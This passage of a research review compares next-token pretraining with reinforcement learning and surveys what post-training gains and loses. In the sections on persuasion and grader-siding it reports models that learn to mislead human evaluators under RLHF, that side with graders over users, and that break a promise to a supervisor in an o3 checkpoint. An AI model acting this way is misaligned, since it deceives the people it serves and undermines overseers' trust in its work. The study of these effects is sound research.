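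Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematical text this way. Its accuracy on the hardest tokens was 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting directly. On 200 reasoning problems, it scored 56.3% before further RLVR and 58.3% after, compared with 51.2% and 52.7% for the original. A control that continued ordinary next-token prediction on the same text fell to 10.7% and recovered only to 13.0% after RLVR. This control is a poor baseline because the training probably disrupted the model's habit of reasoning before it answers. The experiment had no control with equal compute. It also started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it can't show what the method would add to a base model.

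*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) starts from base models and uses a graded reward. The model writes a passage of reasoning c before predicting the next token xₜ, and the reward is

r(c) = log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. Reasoning that makes the token less likely earns a negative reward. There is no ordinary next-token loss in this phase, and the updates change only how the model writes its reasoning, though the same weights also make the predictions.

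This study does compare RLP with ordinary next-token training at equal compute. RLP has the model write so much reasoning that training on 170 million tokens with it took as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model started at an average of 34.2% on mathematics and science tests and reached 43.4% with RLP and 38.0% with ordinary training. In another equal-compute test by the same researchers, RLP reached 42.9% and Reinforcement Pre-Training 35.7%.

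They also put models through identical SFT and RLVR afterwards. The table gives average scores on a slightly different set of tests.

| Model and last phase of pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, nothing added | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary next-token training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B, ordinary next-token training | 42.8% | 65.3% |
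| Nemotron Nano 12B, RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

RLP's lead over ordinary training shrank after post-training, from 5.2 to 2.6 points in the smaller model and from 18.5 to 2.8 in the larger one, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains "compound". Most of what RLP added to the larger model was therefore something that ordinary post-training also supplies, probably the habit of reasoning at length before answering. When the researchers limited the reasoning to 64 tokens, the smaller model's average was only 11.5%, far below its starting point. The remaining lead could be a lasting benefit of the early reward. But these scores are for single answers or averages over a few, so they can't show whether RLP let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't solve even with many attempts.

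In *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback*, Ke and Fanti (2026) keep the prediction loss and use feedback to choose what the model should predict. Ordinary training gives the whole target probability to the token that actually came next. Here a small second network, the designer, can move some of it to other likely tokens:

q(v) = (1 − α) · 1[v = actual token] + α · r(v)

The designer chooses α and the distribution r. If α is 0.2 and r splits its probability equally between the actual token and one alternative, the targets are 0.9 for the actual token and 0.1 for the alternative.

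The designer learns from a small set of problems with known answers. If g is the gradient of the prediction loss and h the gradient of the loss on those problems, a small update of size η changes the latter loss from L to about

L − η · (h · g)

so the designer picks targets that make h · g large. The main model never trains on the problems themselves, only on the adjusted targets for ordinary text. With 1,024 GSM8K problems as feedback, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters solved 29.6% of new ones, compared with 22.2% after ordinary training for the same time on the same hardware. That result comes from a single run, and Ke and Fanti found that the gains tended to shrink as models grew. It nonetheless shows that feedback can improve a skill while the model's own loss remains a prediction loss.

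### One loss, with the data mixed or in stages

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, go further and treat reinforcement learning itself as next-token prediction. Let p(x) be the model's chance of solving problem x, which is the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all answers y, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Then

∇ log p(x) = Σ [ π(y | x) · r(x, y) / p(x) ] · ∇ log π(y | x)

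The part in square brackets is the probability of y among the model's correct answers. At each update, raising log p(x) is therefore the same as next-token training on correct answers the model has just written. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises p(x) itself, which multiplies the gradient by p(x), so a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets a fiftieth of the weight of one it solves half the time.

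If all training uses one loss, the only remaining choice is which data the model sees and when. Song and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of general text, worked solutions to reasoning puzzles, and the models' own correct answers to new puzzles. The staged models received these one after another. The mixed models saw worked solutions during the last part of pretraining and again during reinforcement learning.

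The best mixed models ended with higher accuracy than the best staged ones, including on puzzles larger than any in training. When all compute is counted, mixing gave the best accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets, and staging did so at intermediate ones. Staging often had higher pass@16, except on the larger puzzles, where mixing had both higher accuracy and higher pass@16 at almost every budget. The researchers tried more mixed recipes than staged ones, so comparing the best of each slightly favours mixing.

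Before reinforcement learning, a staged model solved more of the standard puzzles than any mixed model, but afterwards the best mixed models solved more. This reversal is the clearest sign that the combination of objectives matters. The reinforcement learning stage had the same length and number of generated answers for every model, so its effect depended on how the earlier text had been arranged and on whether training on worked solutions continued alongside the reward. Adding general web text during reinforcement learning preserved the model's ability to predict such text but usually made it worse at the puzzles.

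These experiments are evidence that different kinds of training interact, not that reward can replace prediction. In all of them, reinforcement learning began with a model that had already learned from next-token prediction to write and, in most cases, to solve some of the problems.

Song and colleagues found a similar delayed benefit in a 760-million-parameter model trained on mathematics. Mixing in up to 5% of general text, mathematics and code hardly changed its mathematics scores and lowered its coding accuracy. But after all the models went through the same reinforcement learning on coding problems, every mixed model had higher coding accuracy than the staged one.

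## Learning to satisfy the person or program that gives the score

In most of the mixed training runs that used rewards, a program compared the model's answer with a known one. People who rate answers often have little time and no known answer, so they reward what looks right to them. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score answers the same way, including their mistakes.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a judge approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. The model could raise overall approval to 70% by getting three quarters of its answers right. It would earn the same average reward if it still got only half right but the judge came to approve 60% of the wrong ones.

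Next-token prediction doesn't train a model to satisfy a scorer, because no person or program scores the model's own answers. The model can still learn people's errors, and its training text includes plenty of persuasive writing, but persuading a reader doesn't lower its loss.

An exact automatic check approves no wrong answers, so a model can't reach 70% by getting wrong answers approved. But many checks are not exact. A checker that runs only two easy tests can approve a program that would fail a third, so a model may learn to satisfy a weak checker much as it may learn to satisfy a hurried person.

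### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in two seven-billion-parameter models. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Both had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so comparing them before and after reinforcement learning isolates its effect but doesn't involve a base model.

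Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions, in separate runs. They trained one on people's verdicts on answers to such questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This score agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

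They then gave 35 people with experience of close reading three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
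|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems the model failed. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase either, since the evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones.

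Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the wrong answers that remained misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem, and the difference between the training score and the truth also mattered. People judged these small models under tight time limits, so the effect may differ in size with newer models or more careful judges.

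### Siding with the grader

A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards. A model can also learn to write answers that the grader approves of without representing the grader at all, but this is not reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a computer game that learned to spin in circles for points. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward to seek. A model might also seek reward without reward hacking, for example if it considers faking its test results, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and then does the job properly.

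As this example suggests, behaviour alone can't reveal a reward-seeker when the grader rewards what the developers want. Asking the model to choose in a prompt is unreliable too, because it may recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the tester is looking for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed models' beliefs through further training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward one style of code and some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

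grader gap = (rate of the style in the copy told that the grader likes it) − (rate of the style in the copy told that the grader dislikes it)

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority instead would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Over 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as the run went on. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This control matters because later checkpoints might just have learned the documents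 better, which would probably have widened those gaps too.

In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that an early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents had taught it that graders reward finishing the task, and 24% if they had taught it that graders reward honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents was close to 87%, so it usually broke the promise unless it had been taught that graders reward honesty.

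Not every reinforcement learning run seems to have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. Olmo and o3 differ in their data, their starting models and probably the scale of their training, and any of these could explain the different results. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, since a model may reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

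### Why varied training might favour it

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues try to explain why such traits spread. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, gives a quantitative description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

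An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests how this could happen. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The simplest version follows the same rule as the parity task. If training keeps only successful attempts, each round changes the odds of reward-seeking by

new odds = old odds × s₁ / s₀

where s₁ is the success rate of reward-seeking attempts and s₀ that of direct attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, and they succeed 60% of the time while direct attempts succeed 40% of the time. Each round then multiplies the odds by 1.5.

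Now suppose all the training is on one kind of problem, and after three rounds the model's direct attempts also succeed 60% of the time. Reward-seeking then stops growing, at about 3% of attempts. If developers instead spread the same training over ten unrelated kinds of problem, each gets a tenth of the practice, and direct attempts need 30 rounds to catch up. But reasoning about the grader may carry over from one kind of problem to the rest. If it carries over completely, 12 rounds multiply the odds of reward-seeking by 1.5¹², or about 130, which brings it to 57% of attempts.

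*Physics of RL* argues that a reward-seeking habit that starts out rarer than direct attempts at the task can still overtake them if training includes enough environments, and that the number needed follows roughly a power law. This assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at direct attempts does not improve reward-seeking ones.

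Readers of the post raised further doubts. A model that can't do the task gains little from knowing what a grader rewards, so reward-seeking may depend on the skills it supposedly competes with. Arithmetic and many other legitimate skills also transfer widely, so varied training should favour them too, and the toy model doesn't show that training would favour reward-seeking over them.

The starting model also matters, because this kind of selection can only spread traits that already appear. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's traits before reinforcement learning shape what it becomes.

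### A capability, a tendency or a new use

Reinforcement learning can change a model's capabilities (what it can do under suitable conditions) and its tendencies (what it does without special prompting) at the same time. A model that can write a persuasive case for a wrong answer on request has a capability, and it also has a tendency if it does this when someone asks for the truth. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, points out that when a behaviour earns a high reward, the model gets better at the behaviour and also becomes more likely to act on the motivation behind it.

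The results on persuasion and reward-seeking could mean that the model has gained a new capability, has gained only a new tendency, or is using an old ability for a new purpose. The last two are compatible, because using an old ability for a new purpose can create a tendency. All three are plausible, since base models have learned from advertisements, debates and stories about students who write what the examiner wants to hear.

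It is still unknown how persuasive the model could be before reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers could draw 1,000 answers per question from the version that Wen and colleagues started with, use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring wrong ones, and show these to evaluators. If people accepted them about as often as the trained model's wrong answers, the model could already be this persuasive and training only made it so more often. If even the best of 1,000 were much less convincing, the case for a new capability would be stronger. To test whether the trained model has a tendency to mislead, researchers could tell it to state its doubts and point out weak evidence. If people then accepted a much smaller share of its wrong answers, that would suggest the model had misled people by habit and could easily do otherwise.

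The early checkpoint of o3 could already break a promise and sometimes did, and any model trained on code can easily choose between two common ways of writing a loop. In the late checkpoint, these choices depended more on beliefs about the grader. That looks like a change in tendency, but the late checkpoint may also have become better at working out what a grader would want. Researchers could check by asking the early checkpoint to play a programmer who cares only about the grader's approval. If it then followed the grader's preferences as closely as the late checkpoint does unprompted, it already had the ability.

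Wen and colleagues' models became more reliable at winning approval but hardly any more reliable at giving correct answers. A developer who measured only approval would have concluded that they had improved at the task.

If a habit is rare before reinforcement learning, it is hard to measure whether the starting model could already produce it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run in which a model made more than 100 million attempts. A line of reasoning that occurs once in ten million attempts would appear about ten times in such a run, even without reinforcement, but almost certainly never in 256 samples from the starting model.

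The best evidence on access comes from Højmark and colleagues' check of their own method. They used supervised fine-tuning alone to train three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to favour users, one to favour graders and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had been trained to favour. So next-token prediction on suitable examples can produce a preference for the grader without a second objective. Those examples taught the preference deliberately, though, whereas in o3 it developed during training meant to improve capabilities.

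Training a model to cheat can also strengthen the preference as a side effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. That version's average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed much less.

The mechanism remains largely unknown. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The information might still have been there in a form the probe couldn't read, so it is unclear whether the model represented its wrong answers as wrong while it defended them. To study the mechanism behind reward-seeking, researchers could record the early checkpoint's internal activity while it plays the programmer who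 wants approval, then suppress the same pattern in the late checkpoint during ordinary work. If this closes the grader gap but leaves coding ability intact, reinforcement learning probably put an existing mechanism to a new use.

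## What base models do better

Post-training can weaken abilities as well as add them. InstructGPT did worse on reading and translation tests until OpenAI mixed web text back into its training. Other losses are harder to avoid because they affect the ability that next-token prediction directly trains, giving each possible continuation the right probability. A base model can therefore be better than the assistant made from it at estimating how likely an answer is to be right, making unpredictable choices and predicting what people will do.

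### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

In an early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that RLHF made GPT-4's calibration clearly worse on a set of academic questions. RLHF hardly changed the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%.

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports calibration on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right. When GPT-3.5 was about as confident, only 55% of its answers were right.

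A made-up example shows how a model can keep its exam score and lose its calibration. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and gets 54 right. On the other 40 it gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and gets 24 right. After post-training it chooses the same 100 answers but gives each one a probability of 0.97. It still gets 78 right, but its confidence is now 19 points too high. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

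ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. In the example, the error rises from 0 to 0.19. The user also can no longer use the model's confidence to tell the 60 safer answers from the 40 that need checking.

The next-token loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, while a reward for right answers is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer, as the example from Reinforcement Pre-Training showed. Training for reward should therefore tend to make a model overconfident.

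*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the calibration of three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions, both trained with a next-token loss, were better calibrated than the version trained with direct preference optimization, which was significantly miscalibrated. Post-training is not the only cause of miscalibration, however, because even base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering.

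Post-training can also do damage without reward. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration significantly and that RLHF afterwards made little further difference. This is compatible with the argument about losses, because a next-token loss calibrates a model only to the text it trains on. A small set of confident example answers can teach a model to be confident everywhere. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that excessive supervised fine-tuning cut the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions to 0.024, from 0.184 with moderate fine-tuning. First-attempt success on a mathematics test rose by only 0.6 points, while the gain from allowing several attempts fell from 15.3 points to 11.2.

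The problem has persisted since GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training still degrades calibration because developers mostly don't measure it. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that sometimes abstains.

### Random numbers, games and poems

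Some tasks need a spread of answers rather than a single right one. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. Three versions come from successive stages of the open Tülu 3 recipe, and the fourth is Meta's instruct model.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, and 7 was already the most common. But the post-trained models' answers were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread, and Meta's instruct models answered 7 most of the time. People asked for a random number also tend to say 7.

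When asked for ten numbers at once, the post-trained models used all the numbers more evenly, but mostly by avoiding repeats. Random lists of ten usually contain about three repeats, and so did the base models' lists. The post-trained models' lists most often had none, which would happen by chance in about one list in 650.

In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a predictable player. If a model plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent who knows this plays paper every time. The model then loses 50% of rounds, ties 30% and wins 20%, for a net score of −30 per 100 rounds. A model that plays each move a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent. West and Potts had the models play against a program that had access to their probabilities and always chose the best reply. They also tested a version of hide-and-seek, in which the model picks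 a hiding place and the program searches one. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds for the larger models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | +71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | +51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | +6.2 |
| Tülu after SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu after SFT, DPO and RLVR | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruct model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

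SFT and DPO both made the model more predictable, and the final RLVR stage changed little. In hide-and-seek, SFT caused slightly more of the damage than DPO, which again suggests that this kind of narrowing doesn't require a second loss function.

In the last experiment, the base model and two post-trained models, all with 70 billion parameters, each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. People compared the poems in pairs and judged the base model's the most original on all four topics, the most pleasant on none, and their favorite on only one. Meta's model began all five of its poems about sleep with "Softly", while one of the base model's began "Sleep is a temporary death."

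The contest was small, and picking winners favours a model whose poems vary a lot because only its best poem counts. On average, people liked the base model's poems least. Their preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). If the people who supply preference data have similar tastes, training on their choices will favour pleasant poems over original ones.

### Predicting what people do

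Base models are also better at predicting human behaviour other than the reading times discussed earlier. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability p to the person's actual response. The score is the average of −log p, so lower is better. The best model, the 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the actual response.

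Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The average disadvantage, measured as the difference in score divided by the spread of scores, was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for those trained to process images. Researchers usually call 0.2 small on this scale. The disadvantage was largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

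Base models' lead over instruction-tuned models at predicting people has grown with each generation of Qwen. It was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at this, so the widening gap doesn't come from worse pretraining.

Post-trained models may score worse because they make the same predictions with too much confidence. If 70% of people choose A and a model raises its probability for A from 0.7 to 0.95, its score worsens from 0.61 to 0.93. But A is still its top choice, so it still predicts 70% of the choices correctly. Binz and colleagues therefore checked how often each model's top choice matched the person's response, and post-trained models did worse on this measure too. Overconfidence may be part of the problem, but post-training must also have changed which response the models give the highest probability.

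In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 decisions by people who were bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing repeated games of cooperation. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The advantage remained whether both models received the same plain text or both received the chat format.

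The result reversed when there was no history between the players. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they led by 61 to 32 in the first round but lost by 82 to 4 from the second round on. In one-off games, both people's choices and the post-trained models' predictions are fairly close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Over several rounds, people start to retaliate, return favours and hold grudges. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models away from predicting what people do and towards predicting what people approve of.

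The lottery result seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues, who found a disadvantage in every type of experiment, including risky choices. The difference in measures may explain some of the conflict. A model can achieve a high correlation by predicting which gambles are more popular, even if its probabilities are too extreme, whereas every overconfident mistake worsens its score on −log p.

### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

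The reweighting formula for RLHF shows how quickly a reward can remove the spread of answers that next-token prediction preserves. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a lead of only 0.2 points. If the KL penalty has a weight of β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of A by

e^(0.2 / 0.05) = e⁴ ≈ 55

A reference model that gave the two answers equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time. If the same people had each written the answer they preferred, a model trained to predict their texts would give A 55% of the time.

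In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They also tested existing SFT and RLHF models on following instructions. To measure variety, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, compared the answers' wording and meaning, and measured how often they contradicted one another. RLHF made answers to the same prompt much less varied than SFT did. On some measures, even answers to different prompts became more alike.

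RLHF narrowed the output, but it also generalised better than SFT. GPT-4 judged its answers better than those of SFT, both on prompts like those in training and on unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for the model trained on Reddit posts.

Later work questions whether this advantage is specific to reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT could match or exceed reinforcement learning on two decision-making tasks if the examples included varied prompts and worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a simplified model that SFT generalises to new problems when its examples cover the methods those problems need. In the same analysis, reinforcement learning ends up spreading its output in a balanced way over the different answers, which is the opposite of what Kirk and colleagues observed. A reward for correctness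 need not favour some correct answers over others, as a reward model trained on preferences nearly always does.

### Ways to keep or restore variety

Narrower output is better for many requests. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine wants the best answer every time, not a sample of what people have written about it. An assistant can generate random numbers by running a program. West and Potts add that losing unpredictable play might even be good for safety, since such strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive situations.

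A narrow default is a problem mainly when users can't override it, and simple remedies have mixed results. West and Potts raised the sampling temperature of the smaller post-trained models until their predictions had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The post-trained models still spread their random numbers less evenly than the base model did, because much of the extra probability went to text that wasn't a number from 0 to 10.

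Changing the training objective works better. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the usual RLHF reward. The resulting models gave more varied answers than ordinary RLHF models, and GPT-4 scored their answers higher on average. At least some of the loss of variety can therefore be avoided without lowering quality.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, propose letting developers choose how often a model should express each perspective on a disputed question. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective while penalising departures from that target. If p(s) is how often ordinary RLHF would express perspective s and q(s) is the target, the best compromise is proportional to

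p(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty. If RLHF would give a 98:2 split, the target is 50:50 and α is 0.5, the result is about 87:13. Within each perspective, the model still favours the answers with the highest reward. So far Dierking and colleagues have only preliminary tests of a practical version, in which an eight-billion-parameter Llama model moved closer to its target.

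### Whether the abilities are lost or hidden

The post-trained models produce the numbers from 0 to 10 in the wrong proportions. Pass@k can't detect this, because any of the models will eventually produce every number. A better approach is to measure how much help a post-trained model needs to match its base model.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were asked to state their confidence in words, their answers were substantially better calibrated than their token probabilities. RLHF had therefore left the models with usable information about their uncertainty, although their token probabilities no longer reflected it well.

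Prompting does less to restore a post-trained model's ability to predict human behaviour. Shapira and colleagues told both the base and post-trained versions of each model to predict what a human would do, and the base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Binz and colleagues added details such as the participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt, which made almost no difference to either kind of model. Shapira and colleagues still believe that knowledge of human behaviour survives post-training, because the post-trained models did better than their base models on one-off games and lotteries, which they would not have done if the damage were general. That is a good argument against general damage, but post-training could still have erased something more specific, such as how people respond to a broken promise.

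Dierking and colleagues tested more directly whether a lost ability can be recovered. They fine-tuned models to favour one side in questions of cultural values, such as whether to put individual freedom or the group first. The models soon chose that side by default. With more training, they also stopped taking the other side when told to. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF. The models also failed when asked only to identify which answer expressed the other side's view, so mostly they weren't refusing.

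Dierking and colleagues then gave one of the models, Llama 3.1, a small amount of further SFT on identifying both views. Its success at identifying them and at adopting them on request rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, though it mostly kept its trained default. The further training included no requests to adopt a view, although its questions were worded much like those requests. Since so few updates are unlikely to have taught the model both sets of values from nothing, it probably still had the ability before this training, even though prompting could not bring it out.

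The right training can help language models predict human behaviour in experiments. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on people's responses in earlier experiments, and it predicted behaviour better even in new tasks. Its average gain was 0.28, twice the loss from training models to reason. This ability needs the same test. Researchers could fine-tune a base model and its post-trained version on the same human responses and measure how many examples the post-trained version needs to catch up. If a few hundred were enough, post-training had mostly hidden the ability rather than removed it, but a gap that remained after many thousands would be a real loss.
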